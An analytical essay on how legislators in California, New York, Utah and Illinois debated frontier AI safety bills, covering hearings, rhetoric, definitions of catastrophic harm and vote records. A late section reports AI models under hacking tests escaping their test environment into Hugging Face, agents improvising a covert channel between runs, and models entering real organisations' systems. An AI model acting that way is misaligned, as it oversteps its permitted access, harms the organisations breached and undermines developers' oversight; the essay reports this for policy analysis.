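# How US state legislators argued about catastrophic AI risk in hearings and floor debates

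## The bills, the chambers and the record of what was said

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York, Utah and Illinois debated bills that would place safety duties on companies building the largest and most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Most of these bills define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training on that scale is so expensive that few companies do it. The bills aim to prevent rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or shut down an electric grid.

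California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California enacted its law on the second attempt, after the governor vetoed the first bill. Utah's bill failed.

### What each bill would require

**SB 1047 (California, 2024).** Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried the first and most demanding of these bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June 2024 hearing, describes the text as it stood that month. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included specific tests. The protocol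 had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for mass casualties or similarly grave damage. If such a risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2028, an accredited outside auditor would have to certify compliance.

The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster named CalCompute. Wiener promised the committee further amendments, and the text changed again before the Assembly voted in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

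**SB 53 (California, 2025).** In his veto message, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, and Wiener built parts of its report into a new bill. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) transcribes a September 2025 hearing at which Wiener described what remained in the bill. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to make detailed safety disclosures and review their safety framework every year. Smaller frontier developers would have to make only basic disclosures. Companies would confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services risk assessments of models they use internally but have not released. The penalty was $1 million per violation. The bill kept whistleblower protection and CalCompute from SB 1047 but not the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Newsom signed SB 53 later that month.

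**The RAISE Act (New York, 2025).** Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, carried the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. It passed both chambers in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. The legislature then overhauled it in 2026 with a second bill, S.8828. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the amended Act closely resembles SB 53 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before deploying them, and tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if a life is in imminent danger. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The Act has no whistleblower provisions or compulsory audit, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the floor debate of June 2025, members were therefore arguing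 about an earlier text than the one developers will have to obey.

**HB 286 (Utah, 2026).** Representative Doug Fiefia and Senator Michael McKell, both Republicans, sponsored this bill. Fiefia's substitute version of 28 January, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), covered both catastrophic risk and child protection, which the other states kept apart. Large frontier developers would have had to write, publish and follow a public safety plan against catastrophic risk. Those running a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan. Developers would have had 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's AI office, compared with 72 hours in New York, and the fines matched New York's amended ones. The bill did not pass, and the White House wrote a letter opposing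 it during the session.

**SB 315 (Illinois, 2026).** Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, carried the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It follows the California and New York template but adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which Davis Wright Tremaine calls its most significant departure. The audits begin in 2028. The act also requires large developers to keep an anonymous internal channel for employees' safety concerns, and it bars cities from regulating AI. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

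The Illinois debate over frontier AI under SB 315 lasted about two weeks, although the bill number dates from January 2025. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a page from a bill-tracking service, shows that Edly-Allen filed the first of four floor amendments on 11 May and that the House passed the bill on 27 May.

### Who may speak, and when

In all four states, a bill goes to a committee in one chamber, then to that chamber's floor, and then through the same two stages in the other chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, the first has to agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor.

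Outsiders speak at the committee hearing, and how much they can say depends on the chair. At the September 2025 hearing on SB 53, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses in support and two in opposition, with two minutes each. Everyone else could only give a name, an organisation and a position at the microphone. The lobbyist for Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, stated the company's support this way, in one sentence.

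The rule gives each side equal time, but supporters of SB 53 made most of the arguments. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action both argued for the bill. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Wiener for the changes so far, kept its position at "opposed unless amended", and referred the committee to a letter for the Chamber's reasons. Robert Boykin of TechNet, a technology trade association, said only that he agreed with Daylami. The committee had the business case against the bill in writing, but little of it appears in the spoken record of that day. Counting arguments in the transcript would therefore understate the opposition.

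Committee members then question the witnesses and the bill's sponsor. This is often the most useful part of a hearing because neither side can script it. Wiener had no two-minute limit on his answers. Diane Dixon, the vice chair, pressed him over several rounds on innovation, worst cases and people who ignore the law, and Joe Patterson asked how California could bind companies elsewhere.

Questions can also change a bill. Schweikert (2026) followed the Illinois hearings for Capitol News Illinois in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances as advocates say it's only the first step*. On 13 May John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained that the draft would let a next-door neighbour serve as an auditor. Amendments the following week specified who could audit, what an audit had to include and how auditors should protect company secrets. On 20 May Ninia Linero of TechNet still objected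 that Illinois was asking private auditors to make subjective judgments without a national standard.

Only members of a chamber speak on its floor, so a senator needs an Assembly member to present a Senate bill in the Assembly. Steve Bennett did this for SB 1047 on 28 August 2024. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for that day records that the presiding officer reminded one member that colleagues should refer to each other by city, and that members asked the chamber's consent before reading a paper aloud. Because of these habits, a speaker in a transcript may answer "the member from" somewhere without using a name, and much of what members say is unscripted.

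Floor debates can be very short. The California Assembly's journal lists SB 1047, the most contested AI bill of the year, between changes of presiding officer at 3:33 and 3:48 p.m. If the entries are in order, the Assembly presented, debated and passed the bill in at most fifteen minutes. Illinois sets the length of debate by category, and LegiScan records that the House chair moved SB 315 from "short" to "standard" debate, which lets more members speak.

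A bill can also return to a committee that has already passed it. Bauer-Kahan's committee passed SB 53 in July 2025, but Wiener then amended it so heavily on the Assembly floor that the rules required it to go back to the committee for the September hearing. Remarks on SB 53 from July and September can therefore concern different provisions.

The word "sponsor" means different things in different states. In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its *author*, and its *sponsors* are the outside organisations that back it and often help to draft it. Wiener introduced Billen and Olle to the committee as representing "sponsors" of SB 53, and a third organisation, the Secure AI Project, also co-sponsored it. In Illinois, Utah and New York, a sponsor is a legislator. It is least confusing to call the legislator the sponsor in all four states and an organisation like Encode a sponsoring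 group.

### How good the record is

For California, the main source of spoken words is Digital Democracy, a searchable database of hearing and floor transcripts run by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters. The transcripts are close to complete for the exchanges they cover, but they contain errors. In a harmless example from the SB 53 hearing, Boykin appears to "line" TechNet's comments with the Chamber's, where the word must have been "align". A worse error comes in Wiener's opening summary, where the explanation of which companies the bill covers is garbled as "The bills also frontier models trained by companies". The meaning can be worked out from what follows, but a quotation would need checking against the video.

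Speaker labels can be wrong too. The transcript attributes one statement of support to "Meagan Brightwell", who in the next line gives her name as Meagan Subers. CalMatters marks each speaker as "Legislator" or "Person" but gives no party. Anyone comparing Democrats with Republicans therefore has to get party affiliations from another source, and a wrong speaker label could then assign a remark to the wrong party. The page also has no roll call. It reports that the committee passed SB 53 by 12 votes to 1 but does not name the member who voted against it.

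New York publishes transcripts of its floor sessions, and Illinois does the same for both chambers. Official transcripts such as the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Transcript* (2026) name members, which makes them better evidence than automated transcripts. Utah posts recordings, so any written quotation from a Utah hearing is someone's own transcription.

News reports fill gaps in the record, but they can mix remarks from a hearing with comments made elsewhere. Schweikert's article quotes Curran and Linero speaking in committee, and it quotes Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton school, at greater length than either. Iwry made his comments in an email to the newsroom, not in front of legislators in the hearing room, and a careless reader could easily mistake them for testimony.

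Press releases need the same caution. A statement from a sponsor's office on the day of a vote shows what the sponsor wanted the public to hear, but it isn't evidence that the sponsor said it on the floor, where the audience was other members, some of whom could reply. Similarly, lobbying letters are evidence only of an organisation's position and of what members may have read.

Members receive staff analyses before a hearing, and these shape the questions they ask. The analyses can also take sides. The June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 says it will "set the record straight", calls the bill's requirements "not onerous" and assures open-source developers that the models they download will contain no permanent kill switch. It is useful for learning what the bill contained and how the committee's staff answered critics, but it does not show whether any member found those answers convincing.

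### The votes

The official journal records the Assembly vote on SB 1047 as 48 to 16, and that is the count to use. Some reports give 41 ayes and others 48 or 49, because Assembly members can add their votes after the first count, and a bill needs only 41 of the 80 seats to pass. The journal shows that the count on a housing bill also changed that afternoon. Assembly Member Buffy Wicks had the vote held open for 35 minutes while the sergeant at arms fetched absent members, and two other members then changed from "aye" to "not voting".

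| Bill | Vote | Date | Ayes–noes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California Senate, first passage | May 2024 | 32–1 | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| SB 1047 | California Assembly | 28 August 2024 | 48–16 | California State Assembly |
| SB 53 | Assembly privacy committee | 11 September 2025 | 12–1 | CalMatters |
| SB 315 | Illinois Senate | 21 May 2026 | 52–5 | LegiScan |
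| SB 315 | Illinois House | 27 May 2026 | 110–0 | LegiScan |

On the morning of the SB 1047 vote, 77 members answered the roll, but only 64 voted on the bill. The journal doesn't record why the other 13 didn't vote. They may have been out of the room, undecided, or unwilling to oppose a colleague in public. Because the bill needed 41 ayes regardless of the number of noes, not voting had the same effect as voting against it.

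A legislator who questions a bill sharply in committee may still support it. A week after the remark about the next-door neighbour, Curran and 12 other senators voted unanimously in committee to recommend an amendment to SB 315, according to the roll call in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026). On 27 May, after the Senate had passed the bill, Curran became a co-sponsor.

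## How supporters described catastrophic harm

Supporters of the frontier AI bills asked legislators to prevent disasters that had never happened, involving models that mostly did not exist yet. Their witnesses had two minutes each, so they needed examples that a committee could picture quickly. They described weapons, power cuts and hacked banks, and said very little about human extinction.

### What the bills count as a catastrophe

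SB 1047 aimed at "critical harm". In the text of June 2024, which staff set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), any of four things qualified:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
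- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it with the required state of mind
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill put no number on "mass casualties", and the last item on its list of harms left room for disasters nobody had thought of. Wiener defended this looseness in April 2024, when Thomas Umberg, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked how the bill could stay flexible as the technology changed. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Wiener accepted that people could fairly argue for a figure above or below $500 million, but warned that with too precise a list "we lock ourselves in". Senator Aisha Wahab, who moved the bill and had worked in technology, called $500 million "a very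 high threshold".

The version of New York's RAISE Act that members debated in June 2025 also used the term "critical harm", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

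SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" instead, as Utah's HB 286 did. The enacted version of SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with one of the same four kinds of weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evade the control of its developer or user.

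| Bill | Term | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 text | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", no number given | At least $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53, as enacted | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

The differences matter in borderline cases, such as a cyberattack on a gas pipeline that did $600 million of damage and hurt nobody. That would have been a critical harm under SB 1047, but it would not meet the threshold in either later law. A string of related attacks could also have added up to a critical harm under SB 1047, whereas SB 53's threshold applies to a single incident. The term "critical harm" refers to an event, while "catastrophic risk" refers to the chance of one.

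Speakers rarely kept to SB 1047's wording. On 18 June 2024, according to CalMatters' transcript, Wiener told the Assembly privacy committee that developers would have to look for a concrete risk of "catastrophic harm", which he defined as a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or harm above $500 million. The bill did not use that term, and it required the financial loss to result from a cyberattack on infrastructure, an autonomous crime or something as grave. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also used the term, describing the purpose of SB 1047 as preventing "potential catastrophic harms".

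### Extinction

None of these definitions requires anything close to human extinction. A bad rail crash can seriously injure fifty people.

The committee staff's written analysis of SB 1047 in June 2024, which every member had before the hearing, raised the risk of extinction. It opened with three paragraphs from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. The letter lists several risks, from deeper inequality to a loss of control over autonomous systems "potentially resulting in human extinction". On the next page, staff repeated that phrase to describe the danger and wrote that SB 1047 would provide "a strong framework for effective oversight" against it.

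Wiener and his witnesses did not use the phrase in four California hearings on the two bills, held from April 2024 to September 2025. Wiener's strongest statement came in April 2024, when he told the Judiciary Committee that scientists had warned of severe consequences "for our state and for the planet".

Most of those who talked about machines killing humans were legislators with doubts about the bill. At that same April hearing, Senator Roger Niello urged colleagues to watch *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer, HAL, refuses an astronaut's order and kills most of the crew. Niello said the danger had seemed fanciful when the film came out but was now real. He thought too much of the bill was unfinished to support it, but said he would not vote against it. Dave Min, who voted for it, mentioned *Terminator 2* and immediately apologised for the joke.

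Diane Dixon came closest to asking directly about extinction. At the SB 53 hearing on 11 September 2025, which CalMatters also transcribed, she asked what worst scenario Wiener had in mind ("What are we talking about that can destroy the human race") and what the bill could prevent.

Wiener answered a narrower question, saying that his examples had come from the AI companies themselves. He listed models that could produce weapons of mass destruction or help someone take down the banks or the power supply, and cybercrime with huge numbers of victims. He also mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, but conceded that this might fall outside the bill. Dixon called them "great examples", said she did not disagree, and moved on to whether criminals would obey the law.

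Wiener neither accepted nor rejected the words "human race", and he did not explain why. Taking no position made the bill easier to defend, because a sponsor who promises to prevent extinction has to defend a much longer chain of reasoning than one who promises to make a blackout less likely. The case for SB 53 required only the second promise.

### The argument for acting early

Supporters argued that the next AI models could enable mass harm, that the companies building them had said so, and that a legislature that waited for proof would act too late.

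Supporters said the danger could come from future AI systems. Wiener said in April 2024 that the bill regulated only systems "that don't even exist yet today". Ari Kagan, who had founded an AI startup and testified in June for Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, described "risks that current models do not pose but the next generation may". To show how quickly models could improve, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor, told senators that four years earlier OpenAI's models had struggled to count to ten and that similar systems could now write software. Supporters presented the danger as a forecast, and so conceded that nobody could yet point to a victim.

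They relied on the second premise to make up for that. Calvin cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, who had endorsed SB 1047. Wiener and Kagan pointed out that Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies had promised at a summit in Seoul, a month before the June hearing, to test their largest models for severe risks. Wiener used these promises as evidence that the danger was real, since companies do not usually volunteer to test for imaginary dangers, and that testing was possible.

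The promises support the second claim better than the first. A company's agreement to look for a danger doesn't show that it has found one, and the company may have other reasons to sign, such as reassuring governments. By 2025 supporters had stronger evidence. A press release from Wiener's office on the California State Senate website, which is publicity rather than debate, quotes the expert group Newsom set up after his veto. The group wrote that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks "for novices" had grown within a few months, and that the companies' own reports showed worrying jumps in capability.

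The third premise came up on 18 June 2024, when Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who specialises in cybersecurity, told Wiener that many opponents thought the bill premature because nobody yet knew the risks. She asked him, "What do you think the harm is in waiting?"

Asked what might go wrong if California waited a year or two, Wiener described past delays in regulating technology rather than the possible harms of this one. He said industry tells legislators to hold off until the harm is clear, and they do because they feel uneasy about regulating technology. He called the result on data privacy a "complete disaster" and said governments had decided to "let it ride" with social media and were now dealing with the consequences. He accepted that a state could also move too early and too heavily, and said the bill struck a balance.

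He had made the same comparison in April, in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), warning that the horse would be "way out of the barn" by the time legislators acted. Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of the sponsoring group Encode Justice, drew on personal experience, saying she had seen friends become addicted to their screens. In September 2025 Adam Billen, of the same group, by then renamed, said AI seemed to be following the path of unregulated social media.

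The comparison to social media explains why a legislator might distrust a request to wait, but it is weaker evidence that an AI catastrophe is likely. Social media harmed people gradually, through ordinary use by millions, and the frontier bills don't cover that kind of harm. For example, a chatbot that made a million teenagers slightly lonelier would not cause "critical harm" under those bills. If the comparison supports any particular AI law, it supports the child safety bills, which most of these states handled separately.

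Kagan told the committee that opponents wanted to wait until there was "an AI Chernobyl or Three Mile Island". This comparison suited SB 1047 better, because nuclear accidents are rare and sudden and engineers can describe them before they happen, which is roughly the kind of event the bill covered. But Kagan was attributing to opponents something they had not said. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce had asked that states wait for federal standards from the AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), although that wait might have been long.

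Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, made the most careful version of the argument. She said that the law normally waits until harm occurs and then punishes whoever caused it, but that with AI, legislators had a chance to prevent harms so catastrophic that everyone in the room should want to prevent them. Her reasoning does not depend on social media. A late law can still limit a slow harm, but if the harm is a sudden epidemic, a court case afterwards does little for the people who died.

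The argument also depends on the precaution being cheap. Irwin asked how long the safety tests would take. Chris Painter of METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities and took no position on the bill, estimated that they would take a few weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. That is at most a few percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. Critics replied that testing was the smallest of the bill's costs.

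Bauer-Kahan also claimed that both sides already agreed on what they were trying to prevent. She said nobody had objected to her directly about the definition of critical harm. The record of that hearing partly supports her claim, since the opposing witnesses criticized the liability rules, the shutdown requirement and the size threshold, but not the list of harms. In April, though, two Chamber of Commerce witnesses had complained that "hazardous capability", the earlier draft's term for a model's ability to cause the same sorts of harm, was too vague to comply with.

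Bauer-Kahan went on to say that one opponent in particular agreed with her, the founder of a San Diego weather-forecasting company. He had said that government should outlaw harmful uses of AI, which meant punishing the person who does the harm. She acknowledged the difference, adding that he might not want to act "on the front end". The whole bill operated on the front end, so the consensus covered little more than the view that mass death is bad.

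### Weapons, power grids and banks

Weapons came up in each of these hearings, usually in a list. Wiener mentioned "novel biological weapons" on 2 April 2024, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice mentioned biological weapons design three weeks later, and Kagan spoke of another global pandemic in June. In July 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in their analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that a frontier model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic".

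Wiener supported the weapons example with a specific event only once. On 23 April 2024, he praised an AI model that had recently found a new antibiotic, then said that in 2022 another model had generated "tens of thousands of novel toxins" as dangerous as the worst known nerve agents.

The claim goes back to *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), a paper by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues. The researchers tested how software for designing medicines could be misused. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents, and others were unfamiliar molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

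The experiment showed that people could quickly use an ordinary drug-discovery tool to generate molecules predicted to be poisonous, and the researchers admitted that they had hardly considered this possibility before. Wiener described the 40,000 molecules as if they were known poisons, but they were only computer predictions. Nobody made any of them or measured their toxicity, and the study did not show that a person without training could produce, handle or spread one.

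A second problem with the example is that the software was a small, specialised program, trained with far fewer than the 10^26 operations that would have brought it under SB 1047. The bill therefore would not have covered its supporters' best-documented case of AI and chemical weapons. The case supports a general worry about AI and chemistry, but it provides little evidence about whether the danger comes from the largest general-purpose models.

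Supporters' other common example was a shutdown of the power grid. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that developers should test their models to avoid releasing something that will "shut down the grid for six months". Three weeks later he imagined a test result showing that a model "may shut down the grid", and in June Kagan spoke of wiping out California's grid. In September 2025 Wiener spoke more modestly of models that make a shutdown *easier*. That claim is easier to defend because it requires only that a model help a human attacker.

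The grid example was effective rhetoric because a legislator needs no technical knowledge to imagine six months without electricity, and a cyberattack on a utility sounds like an extension of crimes already in the news. It may have influenced votes. On 23 April, Bob Archuleta told Wiener that security was the main concern, and Wiener used the grid as an example in his answer. Scott Wilk, who had abstained in an earlier committee, then promised his vote.

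Supporters said much less about banking. Calvin mentioned a warning from the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission that AI could trigger financial meltdowns, and Wiener included the banking system in the list he gave Dixon. Neither explained how AI would cause such harm. Under SB 1047, a market crash would have counted as a critical harm only if it resulted from a cyberattack on infrastructure or a crime that AI committed autonomously, or if a court accepted it as comparable to those harms.

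In nearly all these examples, a malicious person uses the model to make a germ or break into a power company. SB 1047 and SB 53 also cover damage that a model does on its own, but supporters almost never gave examples of this. Senator Niello, not the supporters, brought up the fictional computer HAL.

### Were the harms speculative?

Opponents objected that nobody could know enough about an AI-assisted epidemic to write a law about it, but they said little about whether one was possible. Jess Meyers of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 would make developers prepare for "hypothetical third party misuse" before they knew what their model could do. The founder of the weather company said that developers cannot predict how others will misuse their models.

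These brief remarks can be combined into a serious argument. Before training a model, a developer would have to give reasonable assurance that it would not help a stranger commit an atrocity of a kind nobody had yet committed with AI. No settled test could provide that assurance, and Painter, the committee's neutral expert, said that many different approaches were still emerging. The developer therefore could not be sure of complying, and the state could not tell whether compliance made anyone safer. On this view, a rule against a speculative harm might target the wrong thing, and a legislature that waited would write a better law because each new model would provide evidence about which dangers were real.

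Kagan had already acknowledged that existing models did not pose these risks, so the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few generations of models, which have since been released.

The supporters' forecast about cyberattacks has held up well. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told a joint Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the company's models had scored close to zero on its cybersecurity tests two years earlier. According to CalMatters' transcript, she said that by April 2026 its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. She also described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's model to spy on about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work.

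The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both of these OpenAI models broke through a hardened simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real utility has staff who may notice an intruder. Even so, AI that can carry out such an attack at low cost is no longer hypothetical.

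The grid example remains unproved, and part of Guru's testimony complicates it. In late July 2026, she said, attackers broke into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota in a single night, with similar intrusions across seven states, and nobody knew of any AI involvement. The equipment was reachable from the internet. Supporters can say that infrastructure this weak will be easy for a capable model to attack. A critic can answer that firewalls and passwords would do more to protect the water supply than a law about frontier models. Both arguments seem right to me as far as they go, and they are compatible.

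The evidence on biology is more divided. Newsom's expert group wrote in 2025 that weapons risks from novices were growing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested something close to that claim in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This result favours the critics, at least for the models on the market when the Assembly debated SB 53. The speeches about pandemics had not distinguished between knowing what to do in a laboratory and being able to do it.

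The trial's result may not hold for later models, and a study of 153 people can miss a modest effect. The trial also doesn't show how much a model might help someone who already has training. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of the company's two danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons of known types. Anthropic was judging its own product, and a cautious company may apply a safeguard before it is certain of the need. Still, the decision supports Wiener's remark to Dixon that these worries came from the laboratories themselves.

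In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was the first serious incident, and it matched none of the examples supporters favoured. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that agents in separate test runs had improvised a way to pass information to each other, and that the company had reduced the usual safeguards for the test. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside contractor had left the internet connection open, although the model had been told in its instructions that it had none.

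Nobody had asked for these break-ins, so they did not fit the critics' picture of a developer unfairly blamed for a stranger's crime. Yet Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack either. Wiener called that gap a mistake. In August, Bauer-Kahan said she read SB 53 as covering a loss of control only if someone could reasonably foresee 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. She thought this left "gaping holes", because a very significant cyberattack might do less damage. Guru added that one of the models in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model, and suggested that legislators revisit the thresholds.

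The critics' claim that these harms were speculative has therefore held up poorly for cyberattacks and somewhat better for biological weapons. Critics were also right that legislators would struggle to specify the danger in advance. But the law erred by setting its threshold too high to cover what happened, which is not the mistake opponents had warned about.

### The October 2026 hearing

At a California Assembly oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October 2026, legislators questioned AI executives and outside experts about cases in which companies had lost control of their agents. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying that it "isn't acceptable" to put models "into the wild, and then accept the consequences". She promised a package of bills as soon as the legislature returned.

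This was blunter than anything she had said about SB 1047. In June 2024 she had asked whether the law should wait for harm to occur, and had made an effort to find common ground with the opposition. Now she described companies' conduct and called it unacceptable. The change had begun by August, when she spoke of "rogue models" and loss of control as matters of public safety.

She was more direct about blame, but no more apocalyptic. In the remarks Leathley quotes, she talked about protecting communities, gave no death tolls and did not mention extinction. Leathley's article does include a claim that AI could wipe out humanity, but as background, and attributes it to a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, not to anyone at the hearing.

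That kind of language appeared in a city council hearing rather than a state legislature. Former AI company insiders testified in New York on 5 October, and *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) takes its headline from their testimony. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was. These were outside witnesses, and they had no state frontier bill to defend.

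In Sacramento, the argument had moved on to what the state should be able to do. Leathley reports that Anthropic had written to Newsom earlier in October, saying courts should have the authority to block AI programs that pose severe risks. Though this was a letter and not testimony, Anthropic was reviving the idea that the law should be able to keep a dangerous model out of use, which Wiener had dropped after the veto of SB 1047.

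## "Common sense", "guardrails" and "light touch"

After warning of plagues and blackouts, supporters had to persuade legislators that the remedy was modest. They relied on the phrases "common sense", "guardrails" and "light touch", which mean different things.

Calling a rule "common sense" means that no one needs expertise to agree with it. A legislator who has never trained a model can vote for it with confidence, and anyone who objects looks confused or self-interested. "Guardrails" suggests that the industry can carry on within limits, just as a barrier on a mountain road affects only drivers who are about to go over the edge. "Light touch" means that the burden is small. This claim is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can compare the duties in one bill with those in another.

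### Who said what, and where

"Common sense" appeared mostly in publicity. Senator Scott Wiener's office promised "common-sense safety standards" and "responsible, appropriate guardrails" in its February 2024 press release introducing SB 1047, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. On 28 August 2024, the day the Assembly passed the bill, Wiener called it a "light touch, commonsense measure" in a release on the California State Senate website. His office repeated the phrase in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* after the final Senate vote.

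In New York, Andrew Gounardes called the RAISE Act a "reasonable, commonsense safeguard" in a written statement of 12 June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). That September, he and Alex Bores issued a statement praising SB 53 in similar words (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025). At the California Assembly privacy committee's hearings on SB 1047 and SB 53, in June 2024 and in July and September 2025, only Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice used the phrase aloud.

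A wider range of people used "guardrails". Revanur spoke in June 2024 of a "global fight for AI guardrails". Bores said Americans had been "screaming for" basic guardrails, in a statement reproduced in MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025). Reporters used the word as plain description, as in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked his expert group for "workable guardrails", according to a later release on the California State Senate site. The word commits a speaker to very little, since both a bill's sponsor and the governor who vetoed it could use it.

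"Light touch" was Wiener's own phrase. He said it six times at the hearing of 18 June 2024, according to CalMatters' transcript, and told Fortune (2024) the following month that SB 1047 was a "light touch, basic safety bill". In September 2025 he called SB 53 "very light touch".

Some of Wiener's allies praised SB 1047 for other qualities. KQED quoted an open letter in which four prominent supporters called the bill "remarkably light-touch", but they meant relative to the scale of the risks, and even an expensive rule can be light by that measure. In Wiener's first press release, Geoffrey Hinton praised the bill's approach and said it was critical to have "legislation with real teeth". A bill can have both qualities if it is easy for careful companies to obey and penalizes careless ones heavily. A developer judging how light such a bill is would then have to consider the penalties as well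 as the paperwork.

### What the companies had already promised

All three phrases rested on the argument that the bill would hold the largest AI companies to their public promises to test their models for severe risks. Companies that meant what they said were already paying for most of what the bill required, so it would add little to their costs. Wiener had also cited the same promises as evidence that the danger was real.

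Wiener argued that a law was needed even if companies were already doing what it required, because nobody knew who would be running them in a year or five years, or what pressure for profit they would face. Kagan added that companies that keep voluntary promises fall behind those that don't. A law would put the same burden on their rivals. Revanur said it was time to "codify" the commitments.

The most important of these promises were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the model's risk below its threshold. Even SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model therefore had a counterpart in these commitments, which makes Wiener's argument stronger than he made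 it sound.

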